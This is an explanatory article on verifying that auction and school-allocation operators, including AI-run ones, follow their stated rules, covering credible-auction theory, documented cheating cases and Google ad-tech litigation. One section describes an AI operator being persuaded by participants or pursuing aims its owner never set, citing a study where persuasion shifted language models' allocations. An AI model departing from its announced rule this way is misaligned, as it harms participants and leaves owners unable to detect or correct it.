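# Verifying that an AI-run allocation system followed its stated rules

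## Stated rules, operators and what participants can observe

An allocation system collects requests for something scarce and determines who gets what, and at what price. Examples include auctions, school-choice programmes, the matching of new doctors to hospitals, and the scheduling of delivery slots or computer time. The operator is whoever runs the system, which may be a firm, a public body, or an AI system acting for one of them. Each participant submits a report, such as a bid, a ranking of schools or a request for a slot. The stated rule is the procedure the operator announces in advance for turning these reports into results and payments. Verifying a run means establishing that the operator followed the stated rule on that occasion. Participants can seldom do this themselves, because most operators take reports in private and tell each participant only their own result.

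### One sale

Suppose an operator sells an object to one of two bidders, who bid $10 and $5. Under the stated rule, the higher bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the price should be $5, but the operator charges $9.

The winner knows that she bid $10, got the object and paid $9. She does not know the other bid, and an honest operator would also have charged her $9 if that bid had been $9. The loser knows that he bid $5, got nothing and paid nothing, as he would have in an honest sale. Neither can see any grounds for complaint, and the seller's side is $4 better off.

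In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) say that each bidder here has an innocent explanation, meaning that an honest operator would have produced the same observation under some possible set of reports by others. In their example, a bidder offers $100 in such an auction and is charged $99. They call a departure from the stated rule safe if it always leaves every participant with an innocent explanation. The operator can charge any price up to $10 without being exposed, but a charge of $11 would expose it at once, since the second-highest bid cannot exceed the highest.

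In this analysis, a participant's "observation" consists of the messages exchanged between that participant and the operator, in order, and whatever the participant sees directly of the outcome. For auctions, Akbarpour and Li assume that each bidder sees whether he has the object and how much he has paid, but not what others paid. They treat these observations as physical facts that no choice of rule can take away. They note that the assumption excludes an auctioneer who hires pickpockets to raise revenue or sells counterfeit copies of the object to several winners.

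The two bidders could catch the operator by comparing what each had observed. Akbarpour and Li point out that the operator could not cheat unnoticed if all bidders announced their bids aloud at the same moment, but that such auctions are uncommon. Secrecy also has legitimate uses. For instance, hiding the winner's identity makes it easier for a member of a bidding ring to break the ring's agreement and outbid the others.

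Partial publication gives participants only limited help in detecting a violation. If the operator in the example published the $9 price, and the loser knew that there were only two bidders, he would see that his own $5 bid should have set the price. With three or more bidders, no loser could tell, because another loser might have bid $9. Operators outside auctions also publish selectively. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new doctors in the United States to hospital training posts, releases aggregate statistics but nothing that identifies individual doctors or hospitals, and its rules limit what participants may share.

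### The basic auction formats

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidders therefore offer less than the object is worth to them, and have to guess how much less. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* describes a buyer who values a concert ticket at $100. If she knew that the next-highest bid was $70, she would bid $70.01 and come out $29.99 ahead, but she does not know what the others have bid.

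The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey proposed in 1961, also uses sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, as in the sale above. A bidder's own bid therefore affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding $500 for the $100 ticket could make her pay more than $100 if someone else also bids high, and bidding under $100 can only lose her a ticket she would have been glad to buy.

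In an ascending auction, the price rises and bidders drop out until one remains. The economist David Lucking-Reiley explains in a review of Vickrey's work that each bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches the most she would pay. The winner then pays the second-highest bidder's value plus one bid increment. If two buyers value the object at $10 and $5, the bidding stops just above $5.

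A seller can add a reserve price, the lowest price at which they will sell, to any of these formats. In a second-price auction, the reserve works like one more bid. In the example, a reserve of $7 would have raised the proper price from $5 to $7, and a reserve of $12 would have prevented the sale. If the operator keeps the reserve secret until after the auction, there is a second innocent explanation for why the winner paid $9, since the reserve could have been $9 all along.

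Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The second-price and ascending auctions have this property, at least for bidders who know what the object is worth to them, but the first-price auction does not. An auction is static if each bidder bids once, without first learning anything about the other bids. The first-price and second-price sealed-bid auctions are both static, which makes them quick and cheap to run.

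The second-price auction is fast and spares bidders guesswork, which explains much of its appeal to designers of automated markets. But a bidder can safely bid her true value only if other people's bids set her price, and because she cannot see those bids, she cannot tell whether she has been overcharged. In a first-price auction the winner knows the correct price because it is her own bid. Vickrey called that format "automatically self-policing", a phrase that Akbarpour and Li take up. Under idealised conditions, Scientific American notes, an honest seller should expect to earn the same from either format, so revenue does not settle the choice between them.

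### Four questions about one allocation

People who dispute an allocation may be asking whether the operator announced a rule, whether it followed the rule, whether the inputs were genuine and complete, or whether the rule was fair. The answers to these questions can differ, and each question requires different evidence.

An operator may not announce its rule at all. Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, argues that people now take part in auctions without knowing it, when a digital platform collects what they do and type and later uses it to allocate something or set a price. A participant's input may be a sentence in ordinary language, and one company may collect it, a second process it and a third use it much later. The participant does not know the rule, the platform has not bound itself to follow it, and the platform may update its algorithm before it computes the allocation.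 In such a case there is no stated rule to check the result against.

Even when a rule exists, the operator may not have applied it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) uses the term procedural regularity for decisions made under an announced set of rules that the authority applies consistently in each case. The paper stresses that disclosing the rules does not show that the authority followed them. A taxpayer who has read the full procedure for choosing whom to audit can still wonder whether the procedure picked her or an official did. The authority could answer her by disclosing everything about how it reached each decision, but the records often contain other people's health or financial data. Publishing some rules also defeats their purpose, since tax cheats could use a published audit formula to stay below its thresholds.

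An operator can also follow the rule but corrupt its inputs. Suppose the bids are again $10 and $5, but the operator adds a fake $9 bid under an invented name and applies the second-price rule correctly to all three. The price is $9, as before, and the winner sees what she saw before. An inspector who reran the rule on the recorded bids would find no error. The operator could also discard the $10 bid and sell to the other bidder, and would only have to tell the excluded bidder that somebody outbid her. Checking the calculation is therefore of little use without also checking that every input came from a real participant and that none is missing.

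Whether a rule is fair is a separate question from whether the operator followed it. A seller might think $5 a poor return on something that a buyer valued at $10, and might even think $9 a fairer price, but an operator who charges $9 has still broken the rule. An operator can also follow a discriminatory rule exactly. Kroll and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that procedural regularity does not guarantee that the practices are good policy. Verification here means checking whether the operator followed the rule and whether the inputs were genuine and complete. It requires a rule fixed beforehand and does not assess that rule's merits.

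### What "AI-run" can mean

The phrase covers three arrangements that differ a good deal in how far anyone can check them.

In the simplest case, ordinary software applies a fixed formula. The stated rule has one right answer for any given set of inputs, so a checker who has the inputs can rerun the program and compare results. The main worked example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the State Department's diversity visa lottery, which selects applicants for United States immigrant visas by chance. In a lottery, the random numbers are also inputs, and the operator could have chosen them to get the results it wanted. Publishing the source code is a limited remedy, because even experts often struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and the published code may not be the code that ran.

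In the second arrangement, used in online advertising, a trained model supplies scores and a formula combines them with the participants' reports. Instagram ranks competing ads by a "total value score" built from the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad, and machine-learning models' estimate of how likely the viewer is to take the action the advertiser wants. The highest bidder does not always win. According to Google's *About Ad Rank*, Google combines the bid with measurements made at the time of the auction, such as the expected clickthrough rate, and recalculates the ranking at every search. Its quality measures also affect whether an ad is eligible to appear and what the advertiser pays for a click. Google's *Ad Rank*, which defines the term, also lists minimum thresholds, the searcher's location and device, the time of the search and the other ads on the page.

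An advertiser knows her own bid but little else. Suppose, for simplicity, that a platform scores each ad by multiplying the bid by the estimated chance of a click. An advertiser who bids $2 with an estimate of 1 per cent scores 2 cents and loses to a rival who bids $1 with an estimate of 3 per cent and scores 3 cents. If the operator wanted the rival to win, it could lower the first advertiser's estimate or raise the rival's, and the first advertiser would learn only that she lost. Rerunning the formula would not reveal the change unless the checker could also establish which model produced the estimates, and from what data. The source code is especially unhelpful here because, as Kroll and colleagues observe, it shows the learning method, while the rule that governs decisions emerges from the data.

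In the third arrangement, an AI agent reads the rule and decides. Albania has come closest to promising this in public. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Its announced task was to assess each tender submission independently and objectively, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). The government has since described a narrower role. In a new procurement system presented by Rama, Diella will oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement"), from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency. Diella will also assemble each company's file from more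 than 40 public registers. The same system would therefore gather many of the inputs and supervise their assessment, so checking only one of these tasks would leave the other unchecked.

When an agent runs the allocation, it can be unclear what counts as following a rule. "Charge the second-highest bid" has one correct result, but "award the contract to the tender that offers the best overall value" may have several defensible ones. If a checker disagrees with the agent's choice under the second rule, that does not by itself show that the agent broke it.

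### Why an operator departs from its rule

The owner's interest is the obvious reason, and in the opening example it was worth $4. That interest may lie in something other than revenue, as when an official cares more about who wins than about the price. Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The investigation was still open in August 2026, with charges but no indictments, and Diella's development was not among the tenders under investigation. Whatever its outcome, the case illustrates why honest software still needs honest people to control it. The government has said that outsiders will be able to audit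 Diella's decisions, but as of August it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders.

A system can also break its stated rules by mistake. Programs have bugs, and language models make errors too. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) found that when that year's models were asked to match students to colleges, they increasingly broke the required conditions as the number of students grew. Some errors are easier for participants to notice than deliberate cheating. An operator who overcharges on purpose will keep the price below the winner's bid, while a faulty program may well charge her $11 for a $10 bid. Complaints from participants therefore catch some errors but very little competent fraud. If the winner is charged a plausible but wrong price of $9, nobody can tell from the price whether error or fraud produced it.

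An AI model may also act against its instructions, even when its owner wants an honest run. A participant might persuade the model to deviate, or the model might pursue an aim its owner never gave it. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), language models allocated work among simulated recipients, and both persuasion and limits on output length shifted the allocation. The models had to balance efficiency against equality and had no fixed formula to break, so the result is better evidence that models can be swayed than that they disobey. That is still a problem for an owner who has promised participants a particular rule, and the owner may be no better able than the participants to notice when it happens.

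There are broadly three ways to respond. The designer can choose a credible rule, one under which the operator gains nothing from any safe deviation. This removes the owner's motive to deviate, but it doesn't prevent deviations caused by bugs or by a model that departs from the rule on its own. The operator can instead publish evidence for each run, usually cryptographic, that the result follows from the reports it received. Or the operator can let outsiders inspect its records and systems, in which case participants rely on the inspectors' competence and independence.

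## Documented cases of operators departing from their rules

The overcharge in the opening example closely resembles a real case. An auctioneer in Connecticut ran second-price stamp auctions in which customers could bid by post, so the winner of a lot should have paid the second-highest bid. In one sale, an elderly man who was a good customer and trusted the firm sent in some high bids. The auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot, even where the next bid was considerably lower. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him, objected angrily the next day. Outsiders know of the case only because he admitted it. Lucking-Reiley published his account in 2000, and Akbarpour and Li quote it.

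The customer could see his own bids and his bill, and comparing them would have given him good grounds for suspicion, but not proof. Another bidder might have matched his bid on any one lot, but that is hard to believe of every lot in a sale. He would have had much less evidence if the auctioneer had charged him slightly less than his bid, by a margin that varied from lot to lot.

Akbarpour and Li also cite two practices that are more widespread. Christie's and Sotheby's could legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids, to give an impression of higher demand. The auction houses therefore probably broke no rule, but *The New York Times* reported in 2000 that bidders could not tell which bids were real. In online advertising, the trade publication Digiday reported in 2017 that some companies running second-price auctions raised the price floor, or reserve, after the bids had come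 in, so that the winner paid more. According to Digiday, neither the website selling the space nor the advertiser had all the data, so they could identify a cheating company only by comparing records. Digiday's report on the industry in general is weaker evidence than the stamp dealer's admission about a particular sale, but the practice could affect far more transactions.

### Google's advertising auctions

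Two US federal courts have ruled that Google unlawfully maintained monopolies in markets where it runs advertising auctions. Both rulings concern competition and do not settle whether Google followed its own auction rules. A price can be higher than competition would allow even if the operator applied its announced rule correctly in every auction.

The first ruling, of August 5, 2024, concerned the text ads that appear beside search results. Mark Israel's courtroom slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the ruling's main findings on price. The court found that Google had exercised monopoly power by "charging supracompetitive prices for general search text ads", meaning that advertisers paid more than the competitive price. It also found that Google had profitably raised prices substantially above that level.

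The court also found that the product had become worse in two ways. Advertisers received less information in their search query reports, which list the searches that triggered their ads. They could also no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google shows ads on searches that resemble an advertiser's keywords as well as those that contain them. The first change directly affects verification, because the reports are among the few records advertisers have of what they bought, and the bill alone does not show why a click has become more expensive. The finding on prices came from a government lawsuit, in which the court could compare Google's prices with those it would expect under competition.

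The second ruling, in April 2025, concerned display ads, the banners and boxes on other companies' websites. Website owners, or publishers, use a program called an ad server to choose which ad fills each space. Many of the candidate ads come from an ad exchange, which auctions the space while the page loads. Google owns a leading ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and the exchange AdX, and it also supplies tools that advertisers use to bid, so it serves both buyers and sellers and runs the auction between them. The US Department of Justice argued in slides for the later remedies hearings that DFP's "final auction logic" controls which ad wins.

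*Opinion and Order* (Castel, 2025), a federal ruling in a related set of New York cases, summarises the Virginia court's decision. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had monopoly power over ad servers and ad exchanges, and that it had wilfully acquired and maintained that power. It did so partly by tying the two products together, so that publishers who wanted real-time bids from AdX had to use DFP. In October 2025 Judge Castel held that Google could not contest most of these findings again in the publishers' case. None of these findings is that an AdX auction departed from its announced rule.

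The publishers, led by the magazine *The Nation* and the song-lyrics site Genius, say Google harmed them by keeping too large a share of each sale. Their expert estimated that 4,986 publishers sold through AdX between December 2016 and March 2024, that 99.88 per cent of them lost money, and that damages were $1.717 billion before the tripling that US antitrust law allows. Castel let most of these publishers sue as a group, but no court has yet confirmed the figures. In September 2026 a judge ordered changes to Google's display business without breaking it up, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google is appealing the judgment and has asked to pause the New York proceedings, and that the publishers oppose the pause.

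The claims closest to rule-breaking are still allegations. Advertisers in the New York litigation say that Google used price information available to no one else to manipulate AdX auctions and raise prices. They cite Unified Pricing Rules, Buy-Side Dynamic Allocation and a programme known inside the company as Project Bernanke. Google's competitors make similar accusations. The *Amended Complaint* (2026) of PubMatic, which runs a rival exchange, has sections on "Project Bernanke and its Iterations" and a Project Poirot.

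Castel accepts that a version of Project Bernanke was in place in 2016 and that Google used it only for sales through AdX. Whether it was unlawful and whom it harmed are still in dispute, and he calls it "allegedly anticompetitive". In December 2025 he refused to let one advertiser sue on behalf of all the others. That advertiser was a lawyer who had used Google's buying tool for about three months in 2016. The lawyer's expert had averaged the damages across advertisers, although the prices they paid under the programme varied widely. About 59 per cent of the proposed group had not used the tool while the programme was running.

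By then the exchange of evidence had ended, so the advertisers had already had a chance to demand Google's internal records through the court. They still did not persuade the judge that evidence common to the whole group could show which of them had been overcharged. An advertiser cannot tell from an average loss, even an accurate one, whether Google handled a particular auction properly. To check that, the advertiser would need a record of the auction and a rule to compare it with.

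A separate case led by Texas may be more relevant to this question. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that 15 states could take claims of deceptive trade practices against Google to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). A deception claim depends on what a company told its customers, so a jury might have to compare how Google described its auctions with how it ran them. In July the judge postponed the trial until a final judgment in the Virginia case, according to Law360's *The State Of Texas, et al V Google, LLC* (2025).

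### School places

School admissions provide clearer examples, because the rules are usually public and the errors can be counted child by child. *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) collects several cases from press reports, some involving favouritism and others mistakes.

Washington, D.C., uses a lottery to allocate places in its public schools. In 2015, school officials approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass it. Two years later, *The Washington Post* revealed a secret report on the special treatment. The new head of the school system then bypassed the same process to place his own daughter, and a deputy mayor who had allowed it resigned in February 2018. Each child admitted this way took a place that another child might have had. The families who lost out could not tell because, as Sirguiado and Xie point out, a family that cannot see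 the random numbers cannot check whether officials followed the lottery.

Two Chinese cases were larger. In the city of Huaihua, a government official arranged places at public primary schools for more than 200 ineligible children between 2017 and 2020. *China Youth Daily* reported in 2021 that a hard drive had exposed the scheme. At Renmin University in Beijing, prosecutors charged an official with taking bribes between 2005 and 2013 to help more than 40 students gain admission or other favours. At his 2015 trial, he admitted accepting more than 20 million yuan.

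Boston's errors appear to have been accidental. The city's selective public schools, known as exam schools, consider applicants' grades, and a fault in the grading system affected more than 100 applicants in 2019 and 2020. Some missed out on places they had earned, and others got in although they were ineligible. The school district announced the error in August 2020. In 2023 it sent dozens of students incorrect letters about whether they were eligible to apply.

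In 2020, a new computerised system in Gothenburg, Sweden, miscalculated how close children lived to schools and made nearly 450 wrong placements. An internal audit had reported several errors by June that year, and in March 2021 Swedish television reported criticism of the city's school board over the case.

The faults in Boston and Gothenburg were in the inputs, so rerunning the procedure on the recorded grades or distances would not have exposed them. An inspector would have had to check some of the grades against school records or measure some of the distances again. A rerun would have exposed Washington's bypasses. With the original numbers, the lottery would have produced a list without the favoured children, and officials would have had to explain how those children got their places.

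Favouritism in these cases affected fewer people at a time than error did, and it generally took longer to come out. The Renmin official's conduct spanned about eight years and the Huaihua scheme about three, whereas Gothenburg's auditors reported within months. This is probably because a family that receives a favour does not want to report it, and the family it displaces does not know that it was next in line. A software fault harms people whether or not they will complain, and the officials responsible have less to hide. But five or six cases cannot establish a general pattern, and Boston's first fault lasted through two years of admissions.

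### How the cases came to light

The table includes the Google search case for comparison, although a price above the competitive level does not in itself breach an auction rule.

| Case | What happened | How it came to light | What those affected could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut stamp auction | One customer paid his full bid on every lot | The auctioneer admitted it | A suspicious pattern across lots |
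| Google search ads | Google charged prices above the competitive level | Government lawsuit | Their own charges, but not the reasons for them |
| Project Bernanke | Google allegedly manipulated AdX auctions | Litigation | Their own results only |
| Washington, D.C. | Officials approved seven lottery bypasses in 2015 | A newspaper revealed a secret report | Their own child's result only |
| Huaihua | More than 200 ineligible children got places | Contents of a hard drive | Probably nothing |
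| Renmin University | An official took bribes to help more than 40 students | Criminal prosecution | Probably nothing |
| Boston, 2019–2020 | A grading fault affected more than 100 applicants | The school district announced it | Their own grades and result |
| Boston, 2023 | Dozens of students got incorrect eligibility letters | The school district admitted it | Their own letter and school record |
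| Gothenburg, 2020 | The system made nearly 450 wrong placements | Internal audit | Their own distance from each school |

No participant in these cases appears to have proved from their own result alone that the operator departed from its rules. The stamp collector could have built a strong case from his bill. Some families in Boston and Gothenburg could have noticed a wrong grade or distance, because they knew their own child's true figure. But to show that the mistake had deprived their child of a place, they would also have needed to know who else had applied and how those children ranked. Advertisers and the families in the Washington lottery had even less evidence.

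In most of the cases, the proof came from inside the operator's organisation or from someone with legal power to demand its records. Known cases therefore over-represent operators who kept incriminating records, schemes that involved enough people for one of them to talk, and companies large enough to attract a government lawsuit. They also over-represent honest mistakes, which officials sometimes announce themselves. The number of known cases cannot show how often operators break their rules. A small, deliberate overcharge in a private sale would normally leave no public trace, and the Connecticut case would be missing from the table if the auctioneer had kept quiet.

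## Undetectable deviations and the credible auction formats

The known cases reveal little about operators who cheat carefully and escape notice. A theorist can instead take an auction's stated rule, work out which departures no bidder could detect, and ask whether any of them would be profitable. Akbarpour and Li did this for the standard auction formats. Under their assumptions, an auctioneer who wants revenue has no reason to cheat in a first-price auction or an ascending auction with the right reserve price, but she does in a second-price auction.

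### A model of private communication

The auctioneer in the model speaks to bidders by telephone, one at a time. She has announced a rule that specifies whom she calls first, what she tells that bidder, which replies she accepts, and whom she calls next based on the reply. After the last call, the rule determines who gets the object and what each bidder pays. The model also specifies how a bidder responds given how much they value the object, because the auctioneer must predict replies to estimate the profit from cheating.

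The auctioneer can depart from the rule. At each step she can call any bidder and tell him anything the rule would have her tell him in some circumstances, or she can end the auction and choose the result. A bidder hears only his own calls and sees only whether he won and what he paid. The model has no clock, so he cannot tell whether she paused to call someone else out of turn.

As before, a deviation is safe if it leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation, whatever the bidders' values turn out to be. Different bidders' explanations may contradict each other. A rule is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff than following the rule. A deviation is a complete plan, so she may follow the rule at first and cheat only if the early replies look promising.

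An auctioneer can cheat before the auction ends. Akbarpour and Li give the example of a middleman between one seller and one buyer. The seller names a price, the middleman passes it on, and if the buyer accepts, the middleman takes a 10 per cent commission. Suppose the seller asks $100. An honest middleman earns $10. If she quotes $130 instead and the buyer accepts, she can give the seller the expected $90 and keep $40. The buyer can believe that the seller asked $130, and the seller can believe that the buyer accepted $100. If the buyer refuses, the seller sees an ordinary refusal.

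The deviation is safe as long as some seller might really have asked $130. If the buyer knew that no seller would ask more than $120, she would know from the quote that the auctioneer had deviated. In another of their examples, the auctioneer gets the result she wants only by calling the third participant before the second. If she called them in the proper order and changed the result at the end, the second participant would know that something was wrong.

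### What cheating earns in a second-price auction

Suppose two bidders each value an object at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely and the two values independent. The auctioneer announces a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, and parting with the object costs her nothing. Both bidders bid their true values. The table compares the auctioneer's average revenue if she follows the rules and if she charges the winner his full bid.

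| Bidders' values | Probability | Average price, honest | Average price, full bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | No sale | No sale |
| One above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Expected revenue | | 5/12 | 7/12 |

Charging the full bid is safe for the same reason as in the $10 and $5 sale, and it raises expected revenue by 40 per cent, from about 0.42 to about 0.58.

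That gain lasts only while the bidders keep bidding their true values. Once they expect to pay whatever they bid, they are in effect in a first-price auction, and they lower their bids. With these values and this reserve, a bidder whose value v is at least 1/2 does best to bid v/2 + 1/(8v) if his rival does the same. That is about 0.56 at a value of 0.8, and 0.625 at a value of 1. The auctioneer collects the winning bid in full, but her expected revenue falls back to 5/12.

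The second-price auction still fails the test of credibility, because the test assumes that bidders bid truthfully, and the auctioneer would then exploit them. Even after bidders adjust, they have to guess each other's bids, which the second-price rule was meant to spare them. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), which reports a laboratory test, likewise predicts that bidders will bid "as if" in a first-price auction.

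An auctioneer earns the least when she is honest but bidders distrust her. If the two bidders lower their bids as above and she then charges only the second-highest bid or the reserve, her expected revenue is about 0.38. This helps explain why honest sellers avoid the format in the single-sale model of *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions* (Rothkopf and Harstad, 1995). *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) also gives fear of cheating as one reason sellers seldom use the format, but puts more weight on bidders' reluctance to reveal their true values.

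### Virtual values and the best reserve

The reserve of 1/2 comes from the economist Roger Myerson's 1981 theory of revenue-maximising auctions. *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Roughgarden, 2016) starts with a single bidder. Let F(r) be the probability that the bidder's value is at most r. A seller who asks r expects to earn r × (1 − F(r)), the price multiplied by the chance of a sale. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, this is r(1 − r), which is greatest at r = 1/2. The same reserve is best for any number of such bidders. With two bidders, a second-price auction earns an average of 1/3 without a reserve and 5/12 with it, and no auction earns more than 5/12.

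To see why, one needs the idea of a virtual value. For a bidder with value v it is

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where f(v) is the density of values at v, or roughly how common such bidders are. The virtual value is what the seller can expect to extract from the bidder. It is below v because the seller cannot see v, and a bidder who could pass himself off as someone with a lower value has to be left with some profit. Manyari and Huang (2014), in notes from a McGill University lecture, derive the correction by averaging that profit over all the values a bidder might have. They find that an auction's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of its winner.

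The seller therefore does best to award the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and to keep it if every virtual value is negative. In the uniform case the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is negative when v is below 1/2, so the reserve price is 1/2.

A distribution is regular if the virtual value rises with v, so the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value. Uniform, exponential and lognormal distributions are regular. A distribution with two widely separated peaks is generally not regular, for example when most bidders are bargain hunters and a few are wealthy collectors.

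### Why a credible sealed-bid auction is pay-as-bid

Akbarpour and Li prove that in any static auction that is credible, the winner pays an amount that depends only on his own bid. The argument has four premises:

1. Each bidder bids once and hears nothing more until the result. The winner therefore observes only his own bid, the fact that he won, and the price.
2. Under some stated rule, a bid of $10 wins at $5 against some opposing bids and at $9 against others.
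3. A winner who bid $10 and pays $9 then has an innocent explanation, whatever the others really bid, and charging him more changes nothing that the losers see.
4. The auctioneer prefers $9 to $5.

She will therefore charge $9 whenever the rule prescribes $5, so the rule is not credible. The only way to remove the temptation is to attach a single price to each bid that can win, and that price can then be treated as the bid itself. The full proof is more complicated because a bid may have infinitely many possible prices. The proof also allows exceptions that occur with probability zero.

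Paying one's bid is necessary for credibility but not sufficient. For example, an auction that awards the object to the second-highest bidder at his own bid is not credible, because the auctioneer could safely sell to the highest bidder instead and earn more. In a first-price auction she has no such option, because every safe deviation that ends in a sale charges some bidder exactly what he bid, and the rule already picks the highest bid.

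Similarly, in an auction with several rounds, a bidder who might win without hearing from the auctioneer again must already know what he would pay. Otherwise the auctioneer could wait for his last answer and then charge him the highest price consistent with it. A designer who wants one bidder's price to depend on another's bid therefore has to let the first bidder learn about that bid during the auction.

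### Fake bids in an ascending auction

In an ascending auction with two bidders, the auctioneer first asks each to accept the reserve price or quit. She then asks each in turn to raise his bid by one step or quit, and the remaining bidder pays his current bid. She can cheat by telling one bidder that the other is still in when he has quit.

Suppose the same two bidders face the same reserve of 1/2, and one of them quits, leaving the other at 0.6. The auctioneer can sell at 0.6 immediately, or she can pretend that the rival is still bidding and ask for 0.7. If the remaining bidder then quits, she loses the sale, since under the rule a bidder who has quit cannot win. She knows only that his value lies between 0.6 and 1, so he will accept with probability 0.3/0.4, or three-quarters. Her expected revenue from the fake bid is therefore 0.7 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.525, which is less than the certain 0.6.

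Smaller fake bids also lose money on average. Raising the price from 0.6 to 0.61 earns about 0.595 on average, less than the 0.6 from selling immediately. In general, raising the price from p to q earns q(1 − q)/(1 − p) on average, which increases with q up to 1/2 and then decreases, so whether a fake bid is profitable depends on the reserve. With a reserve of 0.3 and one bidder remaining at that price, selling would earn 0.3, while a fake bid of 0.5 would earn about 0.36 on average. Akbarpour and Li note that an auctioneer whose reserve is too low can profit from fake bids up to the optimal reserve.

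Reserves that low do occur in practice. Roughgarden reports that in 2008 Yahoo used a reserve of 10 cents for every search keyword, although the theoretical optimum for many keywords was 30 or 40 cents. In a field experiment, moving the reserves halfway to the optimum raised auction revenue by several per cent. Yahoo did not sell its ads by ascending auction, but a seller who did would have had a motive to invent bids if its reserves were this far below the optimum.

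The arithmetic above covers only one kind of lie, but Akbarpour and Li rule out the rest with a general argument. A bidder in an ascending auction does best to stay in until the price reaches his value, and this remains true under any safe deviation. The auctioneer could therefore announce the deviation as her new rule, and the bidders would behave as before. If the deviation raised her revenue, the new rule would earn more than the old one. But the old rule already earns the most that any auction can, so no safe deviation can raise her revenue.

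The auctioneer is restrained because she does not know how much further the last bidder would go, so this argument holds even if bidders are not in one room and cannot hear each other's bids. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) shows how the protection disappears if she learns about the winner too early. Three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1, and she is supposed to charge the second-highest value. If she asks who would pay at least 100, then 99, and so on down, she learns the winner's value before she learns that the price should be 10. She can then charge 100, and the winner will think that a rival also valued the object at 100.

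Asking from the bottom up avoids this, but it reveals losing bidders' values. A bidder who accepts a price of 1 and refuses 2 has revealed his value, even though it had no effect on the result. He may prefer to hide it from a seller he will deal with again. Nakamura and Okamoto prove that, with at least three bidders and at least three possible values, no fixed sequence of private questions that produces the second-price result can both conceal how far the lower bids fall below the price and keep the seller honest. This finding is quite robust because the proof uses a weaker form of credibility, which rules out only those safe deviations that sometimes raise revenue and never lower it.

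The explanation lies in the first question that tells the seller something about a bidder. Suppose two other bidders both have the highest possible value. The bidder she is asking will lose if his value is any lower, and privacy requires her to learn nothing about which lower value he has. The question can therefore reveal only whether he has the highest possible value. If he does, she knows his exact value and can work out his truthful answers to any later questions. She can then hear the other bidders' answers before choosing questions for him that fit the highest price he could owe.

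### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li combine these results in what they call an auction trilemma. A revenue-maximising auction can be any two of static, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three. Each pair corresponds to a familiar format. The table adds the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until a bidder accepts it.

| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
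| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch | No | No | Yes |

A "revenue-maximising" auction earns the most on average among all auctions in which bidders act in their own interest and are free to stay out. The result assumes that each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, that only the winner pays, and that all values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, so one bidder's value carries no information about another's. The claim that the ascending auction is the only credible and strategy-proof format also requires a fixed order for breaking ties and a finite list of possible values, and it excludes auctions in which the auctioneer asks needless questions before making a final offer.

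The requirement of maximum revenue matters because a seller who accepts slightly less can have all three properties. She can ask both bidders at once whether they would pay a fixed price, then sell to whichever willing bidder comes first on a prearranged list. Each bidder answers once and has no reason to lie. The seller cannot safely charge any other price, and she does not care which willing bidder gets the object. With two uniform bidders, the best fixed price is about 0.58, which earns about 0.385 on average, nearly 8 per cent less than the optimal auction's 5/12, or about 0.417. The object will also sometimes go to the bidder who values it less.

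The best property to sacrifice depends on the sale. Auctions for internet ads may have to finish in milliseconds, which rules out several rounds of bidding. Inexperienced bidders benefit most from a strategy-proof rule. Credibility matters most when bidders are anonymous to each other or insist on secrecy, since they are least able to check the auctioneer.

### Losers who pay and bidders who differ

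If losers may also have to pay, the first-price auction is no longer the only credible static format but one of a larger family that Akbarpour and Li call twin-bid auctions. Each bidder names one amount he will pay if he wins and another he will pay if he loses, and the object goes to the bidder with the largest difference between the two. Suppose that Ann offers $10 if she wins and $2 if she loses, while Bob offers $9 if he wins and nothing if he loses. Bob wins because his difference is $9 and Ann's is $8. The auctioneer has no reason to prefer another result, since she collects $11 when Bob wins (his $9 plus Ann's $2) and would collect only $10 if Ann won.

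Twin-bid auctions include first-price auctions with an entry fee and auctions in which everyone pays their bid. The second type is credible only if the object costs the auctioneer nothing to supply. Otherwise she could save that cost by collecting all the payments, telling each bidder that somebody else had won, and keeping the object. Dropping the condition that only winners pay therefore allows more static, credible formats, but apart from trivial cases, none of them is strategy-proof.

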